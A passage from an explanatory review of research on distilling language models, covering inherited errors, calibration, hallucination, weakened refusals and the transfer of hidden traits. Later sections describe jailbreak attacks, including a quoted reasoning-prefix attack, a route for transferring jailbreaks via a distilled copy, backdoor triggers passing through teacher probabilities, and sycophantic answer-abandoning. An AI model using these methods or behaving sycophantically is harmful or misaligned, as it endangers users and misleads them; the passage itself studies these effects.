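With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $-(0.6\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.6 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 1.11$. It would be 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. A training step adjusts each token's score to shrink the difference in the last column, so Canberra's score rises, Sydney's falls and Melbourne's stays the same. If the teacher had favoured Sydney, the same arithmetic would have trained the student to make that mistake.

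The second method trains the student on only the teacher's written answers, as if they were ordinary text. It works even when the developer cannot see the teacher's probabilities, but it loses information. If software always picks the teacher's most likely token, the student is trained on "Canberra" every time and learns to be certain of an answer that the teacher gave a 60% probability. Random sampling would preserve the teacher's probabilities over many answers to the same question, but a single answer reveals little about them.

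Busbridge and colleagues measured how distillation affects calibration. Their teachers' confidence in the next token was off by about half a percentage point on average. Students with 198 million parameters were also well calibrated when trained on the teacher's full probabilities, but overconfident when trained only on its top token. The test covered next-token predictions on web text, so it doesn't show how either kind of student would do on factual questions.

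### Inherited, acquired and retained faults

A distilled model may have a fault because it learned the fault from its teacher, because it was too small to learn what it was being taught, or because it already had the fault before distillation. Comparing the student with its teacher cannot separate these causes, since both may have had the fault before distillation began.

To tell whether a student model got a fault from its teacher, researchers need to compare it with an identical student trained on the same material for the same time but without the teacher. They can resolve most of the remaining cases by also testing a second teacher that lacks the fault and a larger student.

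| Origin | Student before distillation | Copy trained without the teacher | Other teachers and students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | No fault | No fault | Disappears with a teacher that lacks the fault |
| Acquired through lack of capacity | No fault | Usually no fault | Persists with other strong teachers, disappears in a larger student |
| Retained | Fault | Fault | Persists unless the training corrects it |

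In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) used a design close to this one. Their models recognise the sprays of particles that top quarks produce in a collider and reject more common ones. They distilled six teachers into five kinds of student and compared all 30 combinations with the same students trained alone. In every combination, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the student trained alone did. When two teachers disagreed about a spray that should have been rejected, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had, which is clear evidence that students inherited their teachers' errors.

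Even so, distillation removed more mistakes than it added. With the strongest teacher, one student's rate of wrongly accepting common sprays fell from one in 393 to one in 604. Students of the weakest teacher became more accurate than it was, partly because they also learned from the correct labels. A tiny student with about 1,000 parameters did not improve with any teacher, and distillation brought its predictions no closer to the teacher's. These models choose between two categories and cannot invent facts, so in a language model distillation could add more mistakes relative to the number it removes.

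### Factual recall with and without a teacher

He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, ran a similar control on language models with 1 billion parameters. When they distilled from the start of pretraining, a moderate weight on the teacher improved both reasoning and factual recall. The result changed in mid-training, a later stage in which developers continue pretraining on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. These are the averages with a 7-billion-parameter teacher:

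| Training | Reasoning after mid-training | Factual recall after mid-training | Factual recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 26.1% | 30.3% | 27.5% |
| Ordinary distillation | 36.1% | 29.0% | 27.4% |
| Teacher used only where it is confident | 44.7% | 29.3% | 28.2% |

The drop in factual knowledge was small and had disappeared by the end of post-training, while much of the gain in reasoning remained. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the facts the student had still not learned by the end of pretraining. By then it had learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher was most confident but only 5% of those on which the teacher was least confident, so the remaining facts were mostly ones on which the teacher also had low confidence. If the teacher gives the right token a probability of 10% and the two parts of the loss have equal weight, the student's target for that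 token is 55%, compared with 100% in ordinary training.

This explains why the third method helps. It uses the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where the teacher is most confident and trains on the original text for the rest.

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually made some students worse, because the student could no longer match it. In He and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter teacher generally produced better students than the 13-billion-parameter teacher. Neither experiment measured how often the students stated falsehoods, and a student can learn slightly fewer facts without guessing more.

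### Imitating answers without the facts

A particular risk of training on written answers is that the student learns to make up facts, even if every answer is true. Suppose a teacher correctly gives the founding years of a thousand small colleges, none of which the student has stored. Memorising them takes up some of the few bits that each parameter can hold, and helps only with those colleges. It is much easier for the student to learn to answer such questions with a specific year, stated without hedging. Asked about another college, it will then make up a year.

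Two earlier studies made this concern well known. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The results impressed human raters, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and gained little of its factual accuracy. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues varied the share of training questions that a model could not answer correctly beforehand. The model learned the answers to those questions slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. The training answers came from a database, so the experiment tested this mechanism without a teacher model.

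More recent work on legal summaries fits the idea that small students are most at risk. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) trained students of several sizes on summaries written by Qwen3-14B or GPT-5-mini. All of them left out fewer important points after training, but the 0.6-billion-parameter student made more factual errors with either teacher. Factual errors fell in students of 1.7 billion parameters and above when Qwen3-14B was the teacher, and in students of 4 billion and above when GPT-5-mini was. The smallest student may have made more errors partly because it covered more points. The study compared students with their untrained versions, so it can't rule out that fine-tuning on summaries written by people would have had the same effect.

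The same gap affects the evidence on small reasoning models, many of which are made by fine-tuning on a larger model's written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks in models trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) also found that models made by distillation alone were more prone to hallucination, but four models that were fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning became more accurate on factual questions. Models trained only with reinforcement learning also got worse, which suggests that incomplete post-training may matter more than learning from a larger model. However, a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites a study in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning.

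### Confidence copied from a better-informed teacher

A student can also imitate confidence that was justified only for its teacher. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra material, such as a worked solution, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, states its confidence, and then learns to match the teacher's probabilities for that text. It therefore learns to express the teacher's confidence without the information that justified it.

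The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence stated in the training text with the student's own success rate over repeated attempts. If the student answered a question correctly in three of eight attempts, the stated confidence would be 37.5%.

| Task | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
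| Science questions | Before | 31.0% | 89.7% | 59 points |
| Science questions | Self-distilled | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48 points |
| Science questions | Corrected | 50.0% | 38.2% | −12 points |
| Using software tools | Before | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32 points |
| Using software tools | Self-distilled | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32 points |
| Using software tools | Corrected | 70.6% | 69.9% | −1 point |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation raised accuracy by at least as much as confidence, so the gap between the two shrank on science questions and hardly changed on tool use. These results do not support their conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse. Most of the overconfidence was present before self-distillation and counts as retained.

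The model's stated confidence did become less useful on the tool tasks. The chance that a right answer carried a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to under 9%, because the model now reported near-certainty almost every time. The correction raised that chance to 56%. Average confidence after self-distillation was close to 100% in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not avoid the problem.

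Teachers can also be overconfident without seeing any solution. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher was 74.5% confident on average and right 44.7% of the time. Students were better calibrated when they learned from probabilities that simple classifiers read from the teacher's internal activations than when they learned from the teacher's own output. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that hardly anyone has tested whether an agent's calibration carries over to a smaller student.

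### Teachers altered to help or hinder their students

The claim that a teacher's overconfidence turns into a student's false statements comes from *Distillation Traps and Guards*, a study of failed distillation by Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026). They first took ordinary teacher-student pairs of Gemma and Qwen3 models, had each student attempt the same questions many times, and checked whether the teacher assigned higher probabilities to the right solutions. Qwen3-32B favoured a wrong solution over a right one for 35% of questions on the easier of two sets of mathematics problems and 66% on a hard knowledge test. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 36% and 60%, so the teacher four times larger did not favour right solutions more reliably.

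Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of each of two teachers, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Both versions were rewarded for correct answers. One was also rewarded for resembling a much smaller model, which should make the teacher easier to learn from, and the other for differing from that model. They distilled each version into a student, Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma-3-4B. The table gives accuracy on commonsense questions and on MMLU-Pro, the difficult exam in many subjects.

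| Model | Qwen3, commonsense | Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | Gemma, commonsense | Gemma, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 84% | 66% | 79% | 53% |
| Teacher altered to hinder | 84% | 68% | 79% | 61% |
| Student before distillation | 74% | 30% | 69% | 34% |
| Student of the original teacher | 74% | 46% | 71% | 39% |
| Student of a teacher altered to help | 79% | 55% | 71% | 40% |
| Student of a teacher altered to hinder | 26% | 12% | 28% | 28% |

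The teachers behind the failures in the last row were at least as accurate as the originals, so a teacher's test scores do not show whether it is safe to learn from.

Zhan and colleagues found three kinds of failure on questions that the ruined students had been able to answer before. Some answers were fluent but false. In others, the student reached the right answer, began to recheck it and switched to a wrong one. The rest broke down into repetition or lost the required format. When the teacher continued from the same half-finished reasoning, it kept the right answer 89–95% of the time, so in those cases the student was not copying a mistake the teacher would have made.

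They hypothesize that the fluent falsehoods arose because reinforcement learning had rewarded the teacher for guessing and distillation passed the habit on, but they did not measure either model's confidence. As evidence, they cite a large gap between how often at least one of 16 attempts is right and how often the most common answer is right. But the gap was at least as large before distillation. For the Qwen3 student on MMLU-Pro, it shrank from 42 to 30 points.

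Another result suggests that the students' abilities broke down more generally. When the researchers altered the teachers using only mathematics problems, the students scored below 10% on the commonsense questions. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%, so many of the replies probably contained no usable answer. The study shows that distillation can ruin a student's performance, but the worst cases involved teachers built to do this, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary teachers pass on overconfidence.

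### Shared wrong answers as a sign of descent

Shared unusual mistakes can show that two models are related. A shared correct answer, such as that Canberra is Australia's capital, is weak evidence because many models give it. Coincidence is less likely if two models both say that an obscure museum opened in 1931 when it actually opened in 1958.

Li turned this into a test with 400 questions about rare facts. The similarity score is the share of questions on which two models gave the same wrong answer, out of those that both answered wrongly, excluding refusals. The median score was zero for pairs of models from different developers. GPT-5 and GPT-5-pro scored 0.56, and Claude Opus 4 and its update, Opus 4.1, scored 0.89. Li treats a score of 0.30 or more, together with a large overlap in right answers, as a sign that two models share underlying parameters. Scores between 0.10 and 0.30 suggest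 a common ancestor, further training or distillation.

A few pairs of models from different companies scored surprisingly high. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.50 with GPT-4o and with models from Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, which Li interprets as a sign that it was trained heavily on text from several models. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.38, but that is only 8 matching answers out of 21, and among about 14,000 pairs, some will score high by chance.

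These matches are good evidence that specific errors survive from one version of a model to the next. They are weaker evidence that distillation spreads errors between companies, because two models can learn the same mistake from the same web page. The answer key can also be wrong. Li found that five questions had seemed extremely hard only because the expected answer was false, and any such questions that remain would make two correct models look as if they shared an error. A low score doesn't rule out distillation either, because a student too small to store its teacher's rare facts will make up its own answers, which won't match the teacher's.

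Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, looked for a more obvious copied error, a model claiming to be another company's product. They used jailbreak prompts to get past the models' trained answers about who made them. Post-training reduced the rate of false identity claims in Llama 3.1 70B from 29% of attempts in the base version to 8%. Such claims may come from deliberate distillation or from chatbot conversations posted online.

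## Whether distillation passes on refusals, weaknesses and hidden traits

Distillation often weakens a student's refusals, even when the teacher refuses harmful requests more reliably than the student did at the start. Much of this weakening also appears in students trained the same way without a teacher. Distillation can also pass on traits that the training text never mentions, such as a liking for owls, but this effect is much stronger when the student and teacher start as the same model.

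### Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its much larger R1. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with the models they started from. One attack added text imitating the start of a model's own reasoning ("Okay, I need to come up with strategies to...") to the end of a harmful request. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this attack succeeded 7.9% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B and 58.6% of the time against the version DeepSeek had fine-tuned.

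That was the worst case. After distillation, the same kind of attack was less successful against Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, while two other Qwen models barely improved. On another set of requests, a stronger version of the attack succeeded 16% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 9% against its distilled version. When the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's reply, the rates were 36% and 37%, so the advantage disappeared.

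Li and colleagues conclude that distillation systematically degrades safety, but these mixed results don't support so strong a claim. At least two of the starting models were base models, which had no refusal training to lose. The scoring may also exaggerate the rise for Llama, because a response counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, and only the distilled version reasoned at length before answering.

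They suggest two explanations but tested neither. The training data may have contained too little safety material alongside the reasoning, and better reasoning may make a model more inclined to follow an attacker's lead.

### Training on a safer teacher's refusals

Adding refusals to the training data does not always solve the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned three student models on these replies and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. All three students gave unsafe answers more often after fine-tuning, even though the teacher did so on 3.1% of the test prompts, less often than any of the students.

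| Student | Before | Trained on all the teacher's replies | Trained only on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama was not statistically significant over repeated runs. Gemma's increase was large and consistent, but the model's small size does not fully explain it. In a follow-up with larger student models, the rate rose by 6.8 percentage points in a 12B Gemma model and by only 0.9 points in Qwen3-14B.

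Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. About a third of o1-mini's replies were borderline cases, such as a careful discussion of a sensitive subject, which could make it harder for the student to learn what to refuse. The students might also have magnified the teacher's few weaknesses, or lost part of what they learned in earlier training. The researchers directly tested only the first explanation. When they kept just the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen3 became safer than they were at the start, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half.

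The smaller training set could explain some of that improvement. However, the students' scores on school mathematics fell about as much as before, so the shorter training still changed them considerably. General forgetting is also less likely to be the main cause, since Llama and Qwen3 lost mathematical ability while their refusals improved.

### The same training without a teacher

Further training alone can make a student model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three students on harmless instructions, with and without a larger teacher's probabilities. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

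| Student | Test | Before | Trained without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

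In three of the six comparisons, the student trained without a teacher did slightly worse than the distilled one. The distilled student did clearly worse only on HarmBench, for Llama and Gemma. Li and colleagues' comparison did not include a student trained without a teacher as a control.

The format of the training text also mattered. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and both teacher and student used these markers in the runs that produced the distilled results above. For Gemma, success on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points with the markers but only 3 points without them. The large increases seem to depend on both models using the markers, because success rates rose by less than 3 points in the Llama and Gemma runs where only the student used them. An exception is Llama's rate on HarmBench, which reached 30% when neither model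 used them. Budathoki and colleagues conclude instead that the student's format is the main cause.

### Attacks that transfer from student to teacher

Distillation can also help an attacker by making a student model a better stand-in for its teacher. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A prompt that worked well on one model was more likely to work on another if the two represented text in similar ways internally. The relationship was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

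To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each one, the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, their similarity is

$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}.$$

Similarity rose by about 0.14 when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on answers from Gemma-2-27B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in two other pairs of models from different families. Two models that agree on 44 of every 100 neighbours score 44/156, or 0.28. An increase of 0.14 would mean they agree on 59, which scores 59/141, or 0.42.

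The researchers trained the students on the teachers' answers to harmless requests only, and added the students' own refusals to preserve the students' safeguards. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on a student worked more often on its teacher. This was true of both existing prompts and new ones that software had optimised against the student. An attacker could therefore train an open model on a closed model's harmless answers, search for jailbreaks on the copy, and then try them on the original.

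This experiment also had no students trained without the teacher. Distillation within the Llama family hardly changed how similar the models were, probably because they were already alike. Related models may therefore share weaknesses without further distillation.

### Hidden triggers in the teacher

Triggered behaviours like those in the poisoning experiments are also called backdoors. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained certain words. They then distilled students on ordinary instructions, using either the teacher's written answers or its full probabilities. The students never saw an example of the backdoor. These are their refusal rates for the trigger that transferred best:

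| Student | Teacher's refusal rate | Trained on written answers | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 100% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 100% | 0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99% | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99% | 0% | 19% |

The teacher's written answers passed on almost none of the behaviour because the teacher answered normally when the full trigger was absent. But the trigger combined common words, including "name", "difference" and "many", and these words can slightly change the teacher's output probabilities even when its written answer stays the same.

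The smaller students picked up less of the backdoor, but size may not be the reason. Only the larger students started as the same model as their teacher. A shared starting model makes a large difference in experiments on traits with no obvious connection to the training text.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a teacher's preference from lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

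1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, or fine-tune it to have that preference.
2. The teacher continues thousands of random number sequences.
3. A filter removes any reply that contains words or breaks the required format.
4. A student, starting from the same original model, trains on the remaining numbers. The researchers then ask it to name its favourite animal.

According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the original filter removed 23–38% of the teacher's number replies, and each student then trained on 10,000 of the rest. Students still named the teacher's favourite animal more often than control students, which trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. The effect also appeared when students trained on code or written reasoning, and harmful tendencies passed on as well as animal preferences. It mostly failed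 when the teacher and student were different models, unless the two already behaved very similarly.

Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation depends on a shared starting model. In simplified form, suppose training changed the teacher's parameters by $\Delta$. On a given input, this changes its outputs by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output responds to each parameter. A student that starts from the same parameters and takes a small training step toward those outputs changes by

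$$\delta = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is then

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student starts as a different model, its $J$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument doesn't show that a particular preference will appear. It also applies less directly to a teacher that was only told to love owls, since its parameters never changed.

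Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how such teachers pass on their preferences. An instruction like "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar shift from the numbers the teacher writes. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Removing the learned shift from the student eliminated more than half of its new preference. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

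### Replications and different starting models

Subliminal learning is real, but its strength varies widely between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment and added preferences for actors and politicians. When the teacher favoured Trump, a Qwen2.5-7B student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Size does not explain the difference, because the models with the strongest and weakest effects were close in size, at 7B and 8B.

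Even Qwen's results were uneven. It became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. In the animal tests, clean answers also fell from 99% to about 50% of its replies, so the training disrupted more than its preferences.

Transfer can occur between different models, but it is usually much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of number experiments on small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the median increase in that animal's probability among those students only.

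| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models with 160M and 410M parameters | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 points |

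Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so a shared starting model is not strictly necessary, though it still matters a great deal. The medians for different models overstate the typical effect because they leave out the students that did not beat every control, which were the large majority. Many of the strongest Pythia results between different models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

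Training on a teacher's probabilities gave more consistent results. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, some with billions of parameters. The 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Commercial distillation usually goes from a large model to a smaller one.

Some of this transfer was not fully hidden, because the teacher could still assign higher probabilities to animal names even though the text contained none. In one version of the experiment, Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation. Almost nothing then passed from the 160M Pythia model to the 410M one, but some transfer remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

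The study also contradicts part of Blank, Bhatia and colleagues' account. They held that subliminal learning requires updating only a small set of added parameters, with a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each one. Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia after updating all the parameters with a simpler algorithm.

Hidden preferences can also survive repeated distillation. Vo and colleagues trained chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B that learned from the numbers its predecessor wrote. All of the original teachers' answers mentioned owls. The rate fell to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth, while the untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of their three chains because those teachers produced many usable numbers, so the preference might fade faster in an average chain. Every student started as the same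 model, which is the most favourable condition for transfer.

### Whether sycophancy passes to students

There is good evidence that one kind of preference training can pass sycophancy from teachers to students, but little evidence that ordinary distillation does. A student may also have been sycophantic before it learned from a teacher. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five lines of development. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Giving up a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version, so this behaviour is more likely than the first to be something students learn.

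*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how OLMo-3-7B acquired sycophantic agreement, measured by how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user challenged it. OLMo's rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Much of the training data for this stage paired preferred answers from Qwen3-32B with rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger Qwen model abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

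This training teaches the student to imitate the difference between the two teachers. If $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers, the quantity

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy across the students. The clearest evidence comes from swapping the teachers. With Qwen3-32B's answers preferred, the student's rate was 35%. With the same answers but the preferences reversed, it was 0.6%. Direct imitation of sycophantic examples can't explain this, because only 11 of about 260,000 training examples contained a user's factual correction, and none showed a model giving in wrongly.

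In this test, larger models often gave in more than smaller ones, unlike in most of the factual tests described earlier. One possible reason is that many challenges were only claims that the answer was wrong, with no alternative suggested. A very small model that repeated itself would then appear to resist the challenge.

Ordinary distillation has no rejected answers for contrast. When Blank, Ying and colleagues fine-tuned the same student on only the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as in preference training. Other effects of the training, rather than the teacher's sycophancy, may have caused that rise. Transfer through written answers remains plausible, because *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers used in ordinary fine-tuning. A convincing test would train identical students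 on plain answers from two equally capable teachers that differ in sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues varied the teachers' sycophancy in preference training but not in plain fine-tuning, and all their students had 7 or 8 billion parameters.
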